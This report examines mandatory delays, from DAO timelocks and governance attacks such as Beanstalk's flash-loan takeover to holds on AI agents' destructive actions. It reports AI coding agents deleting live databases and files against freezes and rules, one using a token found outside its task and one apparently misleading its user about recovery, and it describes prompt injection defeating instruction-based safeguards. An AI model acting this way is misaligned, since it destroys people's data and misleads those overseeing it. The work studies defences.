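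A delay also helps only if somebody can use the time. When the CME paused trading for five seconds on 6 May 2010, investors could make money by buying when the market reopened, so the CME didn't have to find them. Nobody makes money by rescuing another company's database, so the company has to arrange for a rescuer in advance. In five seconds, only another program could respond, for instance by checking that a recent backup exists. A person needs longer, which is one reason timelocks on blockchains tend to last days.

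The people who run an agent might rush to beat a halt, even though the agent itself loses nothing by waiting. If a company suspends all automated changes after a certain number of errors, a team with a deadline may hurry its work through as the count rises, which is likely to cause more errors. A short suspension gives the team less reason to rush than one that lasts until Monday.

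## Mandatory delays in blockchain governance

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single one controls. Its money and rules are in smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. Members vote on a piece of code, and if they approve it, the code moves the money or changes the rules without a bank or clerk who might refuse to carry out a bad decision. A timelock delays the code after approval, usually for days, because members may not look at the DAO for weeks. The pause in Chicago could last only five seconds because the traders were already watching the market.

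One token usually gives one vote, as with company shares, and anyone can buy or sell tokens. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that DAOs held more than $30 billion in total, so a person who buys enough tokens to win a single ballot may be able to take far more than the tokens cost.

### From proposal to running code

Many other DAOs have copied the governance process of Compound, a DAO that runs a cryptocurrency lending service. Holders of its token, COMP, can vote themselves or delegate their votes. The rules below come from Compound's documentation.

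| Stage | Length | What happens | Who can stop the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 2 days | Members can read the code and delegate their tokens | The proposer, by cancelling |
| Vote | 3 days | The proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour | The voters, or the proposer by cancelling |
| Timelock | 2 days | The approved code waits | The proposer, by cancelling |
| Execution | Immediate | Anyone can set the code running | Nobody |

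Submitting a proposal requires 25,000 COMP of voting power. If the proposer's voting power falls below that before execution, anyone can cancel the proposal, so an attacker has to keep some tokens for the whole week and risk a fall in their price.

The software records each person's voting power when voting begins, and tokens bought or delegated later don't count. Opponents therefore have only the two-day review to gather more votes. Once the timelock starts, they have lost the vote, and the timelock is a delay-only power for them because, under these rules, they can't cancel the proposal unless the proposer's votes drop.

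Compound describes its timelock as "opt-out" because a lender who dislikes an approved change can withdraw their deposit before it takes effect. But this doesn't protect the DAO's shared treasury, which no member can withdraw alone.

### Four weeks to change Ethereum

The first large DAO, an investment fund called The DAO, ran on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in its code to withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took about $50 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. The money went into a "child DAO", a spin-off that investors could create to leave the fund. The rules locked money in a new child DAO for about four weeks. This kept the attacker from spending the ether, although nobody had designed the lock as a defence against theft.

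Nobody inside The DAO could take the money back either. Only the people running Ethereum itself could, because the record of who owns what depends on the software that most of its computers use. Developers first proposed an update that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it after researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. On 20 July, most of the network switched to a different update, which moved the ether to a contract where The DAO's investors could claim refunds. By then the four weeks had just run out, but the attacker still had to hold a vote inside the child DAO before withdrawing anything.

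Some people refused to switch because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite a blockchain's history. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins. Both blockchains had the same lock, and the only difference was whether the people with power over the software used the delay to intervene.

This rescue would be hard to repeat. Ethereum was less than a year old in 2016, and the theft involved more than 4 per cent of all ether. When hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for another rewrite, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea, partly because the stolen money was not locked. The thieves were already moving it through other services, so reversing the theft would also have reversed many innocent people's transactions.

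### The bargain over Proposal 289

In July 2024, the Golden Boys, a group led by an investor known only as Humpy, asked Compound to put 499,000 COMP (about $24 million) into an investment scheme the group had designed. Compound's members had already rejected two smaller versions, and the security firm OpenZeppelin, which advises Compound, had been warning about the group since May. The firm's head of information security, Michael Lewellen, had noticed that a new delegate suddenly had 325,333 votes, most of them from five accounts that had received their tokens from the same exchange.

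The proposal passed on Sunday 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Humpy denied that this was theft and pointed to limits on what the group could do with the tokens. The trading firm Wintermute, one of the objectors, had already warned that Compound couldn't get its money back unless the Golden Boys chose to start the withdrawal.

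Only the two-day timelock now kept the proposal from taking effect. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* describes an offer that Compound's head of growth, Bryan Colligan, published on Monday. If Humpy cancelled the proposal before midnight, Compound would create a scheme paying 30 per cent of its current and future reserves to people who locked up their COMP. Otherwise, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290, which was meant to take power away from the Golden Boys. Humpy then cancelled the original proposal.

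Proposal 290 probably couldn't have stopped the payment. Haig describes it as a way to block Humpy, but Unchained's *compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the defensive measures wouldn't have addressed Proposal 289. The timetable supports Unchained's account. On 29 July, CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) reported that voting on Proposal 290 would open in just over a day. Voting would have taken three days and the timelock another two, so the proposal would have taken effect several days after the $24 million payment.

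The payments to COMP holders were probably Humpy's main reason to settle, but there were others. The price of COMP fell by nearly 7 per cent after the vote, which hurt large holders, and Proposal 290 could still have led the group to lose its influence later. At Compound, the losers of the vote made the concession because they faced the deadline, whereas when the House of Lords delays a bill, the government may make a concession to save time.

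Compound may have given up little in exchange for the cancellation. Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce* notes that Compound had already been planning a scheme of this kind, and several delegates who had opposed Humpy welcomed it. OpenZeppelin later listed the episode as an attack its team had prevented. The firm did raise the alarm early, but the proposal passed anyway and was stopped only because the proposer agreed to cancel it.

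### Two takeovers at Indexed Finance

Indexed Finance, a DAO that managed investment portfolios, had lost most of its following after a hack in 2021, but its timelock contract still held various tokens. Over ten hours on 16 November 2023, an attacker bought some of the DAO's voting tokens, proposed to take control of that contract, voted in favour and then sold the tokens. One of the founders called on members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that the sale had taken the attacker below the minimum holding for making a proposal, so anyone could have cancelled it, though nobody did.

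Members feared another attempt, so they proposed handing the contract to a program that nobody controlled, which would mean nobody could ever access the tokens. A day later, on 22 November, a second attacker, who had more tokens than the first, made a similar takeover proposal, and the members didn't have enough votes to defeat it. But the attacker had bought these tokens after voting on the members' proposal began, so they didn't count in that vote. The members' proposal would also take effect first.

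Neither side wanted the tokens destroyed. They negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew the proposal for about $10,000.

The delay gave the founder time to find voters and both sides time to negotiate. It wouldn't have been enough if the first attacker had bought a few more tokens, or if the second had acted two days sooner.

### Beanstalk's emergency route

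Beanstalk issued the Bean, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Beanstalk normally carried out a proposal only after voting had closed. For urgent repairs, an emergency route let a proposal run as soon as it had two-thirds of the votes. In April 2022, an attacker used this route to drain Beanstalk's funds.

Accounts differ on whether the attack was immediate or followed a 24-hour wait. The technical analysis by gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, shows that both descriptions are partly right. The emergency route required a day to pass after somebody made a proposal, but no time at all between the vote and execution. The attack went as follows:

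1. On 16 April, the attacker submitted two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine, and the other would hand over Beanstalk's assets.
2. A day later, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through a flash loan. This is a loan that needs no security because the borrower has to repay it within the same blockchain transaction. If they don't, the whole transaction fails, as if the loan had never happened.
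3. In that same transaction, the attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk to get more than two-thirds of the votes, triggered the emergency route, took the assets and repaid the loan.

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. The larger figure includes Beans, which lost most of their value. The attacker stole other assets worth about $77 million.

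Beanstalk's founders explained at a public meeting on the day of the attack why they hadn't acted during the 24-hour delay. They had seen both proposals and thought them strange, since nobody had ever made one before without their team knowing. But they thought the two were the same donation submitted twice, and they believed the voting system was secure.

Reading the harmful proposal more closely might not have revealed the attack. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proposal pointed to a blockchain address where the attacker put no code until the final transaction. The attacker also had few votes until then, so nobody could see a majority forming.

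Beanstalk's founders had much more power than the opponents of Proposal 289. They could pause the whole system and switch off voting, and they did both that day, but only after the money had gone. They had a day's warning and the authority to stop the attack, but they misjudged what they saw. A simple automatic check that rejected any proposal pointing to an empty address could have helped.

A much shorter delay elsewhere in the process would also have stopped this attack. If Beanstalk had required even one minute between the deposit and the vote, or between the vote and execution with the deposit still in place, a flash loan would have been useless, and the attacker would have needed another source for the billion dollars. The 24-hour delay came before the attacker had significant voting power, when there were the fewest signs of an attack.

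### Waits that miss what matters

A review is useful only if the code that people read is the code that runs. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, and copied most of it from one that members had already accepted. Members approved it, but the attacker had added a function that let the code destroy itself. After the vote, the attacker used that function to replace the approved code with malicious code at the same address, then withdrew the DAO's voting tokens.

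The same thing can happen to an AI agent's user without an attacker. The user might approve a clean-up script, and another step in the agent's work might edit that script before it runs. The hold should apply to one exact version of the script, and any edit should restart the hold.

Other delays cover only part of the system. Wango and colleagues describe the theft of about $70 million from the payment service UPCX in April 2025. Users had to wait one to three days to withdraw money, and changes approved by vote took effect only after seven days. But administrators could replace the software immediately. An attacker who had gained control of an administrator's account installed a version without the wait and moved 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

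Compound gives its timelock contract control of all its other contracts, so an administrator can't go around the timelock to replace the software. The minimum delay is written into the timelock's own code.

### Few voters and weak warnings

Feichtinger and colleagues studied 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs. In half of them, someone used a large holding of voting tokens that they had bought, borrowed or already owned. Security auditors rarely look for this because they concentrate on faults in the code.

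The same study examined 26 DAOs as of 31 March 2024. On average, only 5 per cent of all tokens were used in a vote. Of the 18 DAOs with a listed timelock, 12 had a two-day delay, and the others had delays ranging from zero to seven days. About ten DAOs began voting one block after a proposal appeared, which on Ethereum is about 12 seconds. This leaves almost no time to gather votes against a surprise proposal if tokens count only when their owners delegated them before voting began.

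None of these DAOs had a dependable way to warn members. They relied on X, Telegram and Discord, where a message reaches only people who happen to be looking. In 2023, an attacker tested whether members of another DAO, Synthetify, would notice new proposals by submitting more than 20 meaningless ones over two months. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal containing code to take the DAO's money, and it passed without opposition.

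The 5 per cent average turnout understates how well DAOs can sometimes mobilise against a threat, because most votes are routine. Compound's average was also about 5 per cent, but the votes against Proposal 289 alone came to about 6 per cent of all COMP. The warnings probably raised turnout, but the opponents still lost because Humpy's side had prepared for months.

Paying someone to review proposals is more reliable. In early 2024, OpenZeppelin's staff were checking a routine Compound proposal when they found the wrong address for a transfer. The mistake would have made about $120,000 of COMP permanently inaccessible. They told the proposer, who cancelled the proposal. This is the easiest kind of case for a delay, because the proposer wanted to know about the mistake and could act on it.

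Reviewing proposals also takes a lot of work. Tally's *OpenZeppelin Security Partnership* (2025) gives OpenZeppelin's own count of more than 180 Compound proposals reviewed in a year, or about one every two days. A small DAO may not be able to afford that much review, and Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tend to be more at risk.

### When the repair has to wait

Compound's week-long process can also prolong the damage from a mistake. In late September 2021, its members approved an update to the program that rewards users with COMP. The update contained an error that let some users claim far too much. Nobody caught the error during the full review, vote and timelock, and the repair then had to go through the same process. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, announced that no one could switch off the payments in the meantime.

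Leshner first estimated that the error could release at most 280,000 COMP, then worth more than $80 million. But the program drew its COMP from a larger reserve, and anyone could trigger a top-up. On 3 October, while the repair was waiting, somebody triggered one that added about 200,000 COMP, worth more than $60 million, and brought the total at risk to roughly $150 million. The final loss was smaller because users didn't claim all of the COMP and some returned what they had received.

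The top-up is the clearest example of harm from the delay. Compound's developers already knew about the error and that a top-up would make it worse, but they could only ask people not to trigger one.

Compound had an emergency power, but it didn't cover this fault. A group called the Pause Guardian can only switch off new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' assets, so it can't stop reward payments. The power's designers had to guess in advance which parts might fail.

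Even so, the Pause Guardian's power is much safer than Beanstalk's emergency route, which let whoever had two-thirds of the votes run any code. The Guardian can't switch a function back on, change any code or stop users from repaying loans and withdrawing their money. A thief who took over the role could interrupt Compound's lending for a week or so but couldn't steal from it. A company could do something similar with an AI agent by letting any member of staff stop all deletions immediately, while keeping the mandatory delay on deletions.

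### Adding someone who can cancel

In March 2024, roughly a third of the 26 DAOs had a guardian, a person or group with special powers such as cancelling a proposal. Compound and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which sells readable names for blockchain accounts, had none, but each added one later that year. Compound's guardian is a group of community members who can cancel a proposal they judge malicious or technically unsound. They act through a shared account that requires several of them to approve any action. A guardian can veto a proposal until the timelock ends, so the DAO no longer has to hope that the proposer will accept a deal.

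The guardian can also misuse the power. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that a DAO may end up able to pass only what its guardian allows. ENS limited this risk by giving its council only the power to cancel and by requiring four of its eight members to agree. Both DAOs also set the power to end on a specific date unless members voted to renew it.

These dates created gaps in the guardian's power. Compound's guardian lost its power on 17 February 2025, and nobody proposed a renewal until 26 March, according to Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). The power expired again that September before members renewed it. Anyone can look up the end date on the blockchain, so an attacker could time an attack for a gap. In Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), members agreed to extend the power to February 2030, which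 makes gaps less likely but leaves the same group in place for much longer.

At ENS, the council's power was due to end on 24 July 2026. avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, proposed extending it for two more years, arguing that the treasury was still large compared with the number of tokens used to vote. ENS lists that proposal as rejected.

Lido, a large DAO, follows its main vote with an objection phase, in which people can vote against a proposal or switch from supporting it to opposing it, but nobody can add support. This can stop an attacker from winning with a large block of last-minute votes, and it doesn't require members to trust a small group. But enough opponents still have to notice the proposal and vote before the phase ends.

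## Holding an AI agent's action before it takes effect

Compound's timelock covers every route to its software. Most companies' computer systems have several routes, so an AI agent may bypass a hold on one by using another. A company can put the hold in the agent's instructions, in the software that runs the agent, or in the system the agent acts on, and this choice largely determines how easily the agent can bypass it.

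### Where to put the hold

The simplest hold is a written instruction to wait for permission. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze" while using a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a database anyway. It also appears to have misled Lemkin about whether the data could be recovered, so in such cases it is worth checking with the service that stores the data before giving up on it.

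*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) explains that instructions are a weak control because a model processes its safety rules the same way as everything else it reads, including web pages and e-mails an attacker may have written. Nothing inside the model reliably separates the rules from the other text. Instructions can make harmful requests rarer, but they can't hold back a request the model has already made.

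The software that runs an AI agent can hold the agent's action before it takes effect. Fokou proposes running the model and the tools as separate programs, with a checker between them that the model can't alter. Fokou sent 280 attacks straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the model, and the checker blocked 98.9 per cent of them.

That result covers only actions that pass through the checker. A colleague's agent running on a laptop without the same software would bypass it. The checker also has to recognise what a request will do. If it holds every use of a "delete database" tool, it may still let through a general command that sends the same deletion request over the internet.

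A hold in the system that stores the data can cover every agent and tool, but only if designers attach it to the deletion itself, not just to the website.

| Where the hold sits | What makes the agent wait | How an action can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The model's compliance | The model requests the action anyway |
| The software that runs the agent | A program that receives each tool call | The program doesn't recognise the action, or another agent takes it |
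| One interface of the target system | The website or app | The agent uses a different interface |
| The operation itself | The code that every interface relies on | Someone with enough access removes or overrides the wait |

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions included rules against destructive actions, and the database host, a cloud company called Railway, had a 48-hour hold on deletions.

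The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It describes these steps:

1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage space that Railway attaches to a service.
2. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deletions.
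3. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's programming interface, or API. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which would have been soon enough to cancel a deletion with a 48-hour hold. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the drivers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer.

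Some reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describe a 30-hour outage, but Crane's own figure is the length of the wait for an answer about recovery. The length of the full outage is unclear because customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps, by the time Crane wrote.

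The agent's reasons are also uncertain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its action. Crane also doesn't say whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking, so it is unclear whether its approval prompts failed or were switched off.

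### What Railway says happened

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab published the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms the central facts and reproduces the same deletion command. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website, the dashboard, had 48 hours to undo it. The API carried out the same deletion immediately. The two accounts differ on other points:

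| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway had no way to limit what a token could do, and gave no warning | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway made it easy to pick the broadest one |
| The backups | They were in the deleted volume and went with it | They looked unavailable on the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| The lost data | Three months of records were missing | Railway recovered all of it |

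The accounts of the data differ mostly in timing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had sent word of the recovery. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway restored the data within an hour, which must mean within an hour of the chief executive stepping in. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from the disaster backups.

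Both sides are partly right about tokens. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, and one limited to staging would have protected the live database. But these tokens did not restrict which operations could be performed there, so a token meant for managing the live site's domains could apparently still have been used to delete its database.

When PocketOS lost its database through Railway's API, Railway already knew that its hold did not cover API deletions. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer trying to repair a service had deleted the wrong volume through the API and lost live data. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window covered only the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that a deletion would be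 permanent.

Railway added a delay to API deletions within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway delayed the deletion of backups too. Railway also promotes a separate connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. That connection alone wouldn't have stopped this agent, because the agent found an older token and used the ordinary API.

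### How a soft delete works

Railway's hold is a soft delete. Abdelwahab described the process before the incident in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*:

1. Someone asks the dashboard to delete a volume. Railway checks that they are an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor authentication, asks for the second proof of identity.
2. The software records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and e-mails the administrators.
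3. It then waits for either a cancellation or the end of the 48 hours.
4. If somebody cancels, the software clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it disconnects the volume from any services, destroys the data and tidies up the records.

A soft delete hides the data at once, so PocketOS's customers would still have lost access to their bookings on Friday, but that loss would have alerted Crane while the data was recoverable. The warning is much weaker for something like an archive of old tax records, which nobody may try to open until months after the 48 hours have passed.

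The simplified code that Abdelwahab published deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if the user's name or the record of the change is missing. A safer design would refuse an incomplete request. The code also accepts a message that ends the wait early and deletes the data, so anyone who can send that message can bypass the hold.

Some customers want to skip the hold. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan asks for a way to force the deletion of a volume, because it still counted towards their storage limit and they couldn't install a replacement. Railway could solve this problem without weakening the hold by not counting volumes awaiting deletion towards the limit.

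A hold can also confuse people who don't know it is there. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how a user called meirelon tried five times to delete a volume after Railway changed its API. Each time the software reported success, but the volume was still listed because its 48-hour hold hadn't ended. The volume didn't appear on the dashboard, and the link for restoring it was in an e-mail. An agent would get the same misleading message and might reasonably tell its user that the data had been permanently deleted. It might also look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

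### Copies the agent can't reach

A soft delete protects data only if the agent can't destroy the hidden copy too. In September 2026, a developer told Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to change only a test copy of a project. The agent wrote a clean-up script that mishandled a type of Windows folder link and deleted the real files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the loss at about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the script damaged the project's local Git data, the version history programmers normally use to undo mistakes.

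In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a job that involved renumbering pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

A soft delete adds little protection if the agent's token can also empty the bin, since destroying the files then takes only one more step. It can be safe to let the agent restore data, but only a separate account should be able to destroy it before the retention period ends.

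### Effects outside the system

A soft delete works because the service that hides the data still has it. Soft deletion can't undo a sent message or a leak, because other people already have copies. If an agent publishes customers' addresses for ten minutes, taking the page down limits how many people see them but doesn't help customers whose addresses strangers have already copied.

Recovering a completed payment usually requires the recipient's agreement or a dispute through the bank. Reversing a command may not reverse the physical damage it caused. If an agent turns off the heating in a greenhouse overnight and the seedlings die, turning it back on in the morning won't revive them.

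*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a company that restores its code after an agent's mistake, while a message the agent sent stays public. Developers rarely explain how their systems handle such mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Forty made clear how the agent's tools worked, but only six made clear where a person or policy could intervene before an action, and only two made clear how to recover afterwards. These counts don't show how common such controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail and some systems may have controls that their documents leave out.

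Restoring the agent to an earlier point can make things worse. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's information from the changes it has made in the world. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, then hits an error, and its software returns it to a point before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what the agent can retry.

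### Staging, cancellation windows and compensation

When nobody can undo an action, the delay has to come before it. Staging lets the agent prepare the whole action without carrying it out. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes in a list, and a person can inspect them and remove individual items before applying the rest. An agent could likewise write fifty e-mails as drafts, or enter payments in a queue that an accountant releases in the afternoon. Staging disrupts the agent's work little when the next step doesn't depend on the result, but it is harder to use when the agent needs a customer's reply before it can continue.

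With a cancellation window, an agent's action takes effect automatically after a delay unless someone stops it. An e-mail service might hold a message for ten minutes, so that a user could catch a wrong attachment without approving every message. But unless the user is told what the agent is about to send, they will probably have no reason to look during those ten minutes.

Compensation is an action that offsets an earlier one without restoring things exactly. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the "saga", a method for long database transactions that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step in a saga has a matching step that counteracts it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and the cheap seat may be gone when they rebook.

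Tallam notes that compensation works only if the system that received the action offers a way to counteract it, such as a cancel function for a booking. Tallam also allows the software to roll back a task when nobody answers a request for a decision in time, undoing the earlier steps instead of carrying on with the rest.

Users need to know which effects of an action a rollback can't reverse, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview screen that marks them. The paper treats a follow-up message that cancels a mistaken notification as compensation, but a completed financial settlement as irreversible. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a reviewer can see what undoing the action would involve while they can still refuse to allow it.

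### Five levels of reversibility

A company can't sensibly hold every action, so it needs a way to decide which ones to hold. It could use Waghmare and Sufi's five classes. The 536 tools they rated come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
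| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act freely | 333 |
| R1: restorable | The person or agent responsible can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2: compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3: hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Ask each time | 39 |
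| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

By these definitions, deleting a Railway volume from the dashboard was roughly R1, since the owner could restore it. Deleting it through the API was R3 at best, because PocketOS needed Railway's staff to recover the data. An action's class therefore depends partly on the route used to perform it. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. This is a sensible precaution against unfamiliar routes, but it will also produce unnecessary prompts.

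MCP tools can already carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these don't describe how anyone would recover from a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels on 481 tools into their classes, and the result differed from their own rating for 118. A system that relied on the labels would have let 20 tools act without the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's ratings required, and would have requested approval for 41 others that didn't need it under those ratings.

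### Testing the classes on recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi then applied several approval rules to recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In 949 of those runs, the test's designers had planted an attack, such as a hidden instruction to send data to a stranger. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to specific actions.

Their software would have requested approval before that action in all 29 cases. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, would have led to a request in 18. The difference arises because the software keeps track of whether an agent has read any data. Once it has, any later action that could send data out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because an agent can leak a password by putting it in the address it requests.

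The advantage depends entirely on treating web visits this way. When Waghmare and Sufi counted them as ordinary reading, their software also caught only 18. The precaution isn't unreasonable, but the result is evidence for it more than for the five classes.

The extra protection would have added only nine approval prompts to the simpler rule's total across 1,209 runs without an attack, bringing it to 1,904. But both rules produce nearly 1.6 prompts per run. Of the 770 such runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Approval fatigue was therefore already likely to be a problem under the simpler rule, and the extra protection makes it very little worse.

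These figures measure when the software would have asked the user, not whether it would have prevented harm. The recordings continue as if nobody had interrupted, so they can't show whether a user would have refused or whether the agent would have tried something else. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer agents may take different steps.

The ratings are another weak point. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with help from an AI system, and only Sufi reviewed them. Of the 148 ratings Sufi gave in a sample of 150 tools, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi gave 139 of these ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. There is therefore no measure of whether independent reviewers would agree. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had rated R1, but Sufi placed only two tools in that class. A company that let its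 agents act freely up to R1 would get very different results from the two sets of ratings.

Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text typed into a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text typed into a more elaborate editor. The tests used different methods in different browsers, so Safari itself may not have caused the difference, but the results still show that "close tab" is too vague to rate for reversibility.

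### Harm from many small actions

Small actions can add up to serious harm without triggering a hold. Suppose a company lets its customer service agent give refunds of up to $500 without approval. If the agent misreads the returns policy and gives 400 customers $40 each, the company loses $16,000 without any of the refunds being held.

The pre-approved budget in Waghmare and Sufi's R2 class is a partial answer. With a budget of $2,000 a day, the agent would have to stop and ask after 50 refunds. The company would still lose the $2,000, so the budget should be no larger than a loss the company can accept. The budget should also apply to the account that pays the refunds, because if each agent had its own, ten copies could give away $20,000 in a day.

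The September file deletion shows why it matters what the software counts. The agent ran one script, so a limit on tool calls would have counted it as a single action. According to the French report, the script deleted 48,218 files, or about 470 a second. A limit of 500 deletions in the file system would have stopped it after roughly one second. Crane asks hosting companies for a similar limit on how quickly anyone can carry out destructive operations.

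Counting works less well when the harm has no obvious unit. An agent might read a customer's name in one step, find their employer in another and put both in a public document in a third. Each step could be acceptable alone. Waghmare and Sufi's software covers some such cases by recording that the agent has read data before it tries to send anything out. Fokou proposes labelling sensitive data and carrying the label through each later step, so that the final request is labelled with what it contains. Both methods can fail if the agent passes the data to another system that doesn't keep the record or label.

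When an agent's changes stay inside a company's own systems, keeping every earlier version may be easier than guessing which combinations of changes are dangerous. Keeping versions covers small changes as well as large ones and doesn't interrupt the agent. But the company has to keep them for longer than it takes to discover a mistake. If an agent puts the wrong tax code on a few invoices each day and an accountant finds out at the end of the quarter, a 48-hour recovery window will have expired for nearly all of them.

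## Whether reviewers can use the time

Keeping old versions of files doesn't help with a payment or an e-mail that has already gone out. For actions like these, somebody has to review the request during the hold and stop it if it is wrong. Researchers tested how well people do this long before AI agents existed, mostly with pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation, ranging from one where a person does everything to one where the computer ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

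On this scale, an approval prompt is level 5 and a cancellation window is level 6. Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

### Experiments on vetoes with a time limit

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a time-limited veto in a simulated air strike. Twelve people, including students and military personnel, each supervised four armed drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the control software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself, displaying a box up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could veto the action. In the other versions, the operator gave every command to arm or fire.

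Occasionally a message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone fired on it. Operators still destroyed eight of these targets, seven of them in the busier session. Operators with the veto made more of these errors than two of the other groups. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it.

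This is weak evidence, because the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Operators with the most basic version also made more of these errors, and they fired every weapon by hand, so automation can't explain their mistakes.

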